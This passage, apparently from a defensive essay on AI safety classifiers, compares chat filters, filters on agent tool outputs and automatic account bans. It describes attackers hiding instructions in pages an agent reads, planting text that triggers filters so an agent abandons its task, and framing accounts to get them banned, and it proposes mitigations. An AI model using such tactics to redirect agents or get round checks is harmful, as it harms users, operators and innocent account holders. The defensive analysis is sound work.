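It makes sense to try changing the consequences first because two-sided robustness can raise the miss rate under attack. In the earlier bell-curve example, the rate rose from 63% to 91%. The table shows the procedure applied to three classifiers.

| | Chat filter | Filter on tool outputs | Automatic account ban |
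| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can alter the input | The user | Authors of the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads | The account holder, and anyone whose text or complaints count against the account |
| Who gains from a miss | A user who wants harmful help | An author who hides instructions for the agent | An account holder who misuses the service |
| Who gains from a false positive | Almost nobody | Someone who wants the agent to stop or to skip a check | A rival or a harasser |
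| What a flag triggers | One refusal | A missing output or an abandoned task | Loss of the account |
| Robustness needed | One-sided | Two-sided, unless a flag leads to another check | Two-sided |

For a chat filter, Kumar and colleagues' argument holds as long as the user writes the whole prompt. If the user pastes in a document, shares the chat or installs someone else's template, other people can also alter the input, and the operator should treat their text like tool output.

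The best response to a flagged tool output depends on the agent's task. An agent that is comparing ten hotels can skip a flagged web page and carry on, so a hotel that plants text on its own page to trigger the filter only removes itself from the comparison. But if a rival can plant that text in a customer review on the page, the filter should remove the review and keep the rest. An agent that audits documents shouldn't skip any, so it should send a flagged document to a different checker or a person and withhold approval in the meantime. If either agent abandons its whole task after any flag, anyone who can write something it reads can stop the task by planting such text.

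Account bans need the most care, because errors accumulate and the penalty lasts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of benign messages and the service bans an account after one flag. If errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of being banned. Requiring three flags lowers this to 1.4%, although false positives would probably cluster for some users, such as chemists. Requiring three flags hardly slows down an attacker who can plant text in the victim's account, since they can plant it three times.

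An operator can make such an attack harder by counting only text that the account holder wrote, and by treating complaints from other users as a reason to look at the account rather than as evidence against it. On a business account, the company's customers may write most of the messages, so one malicious customer could get the whole company banned. The service should therefore be able to block that customer alone. A person should also review each ban before it takes effect, and the operator should limit how many cases any one complainant can add to the review queue.
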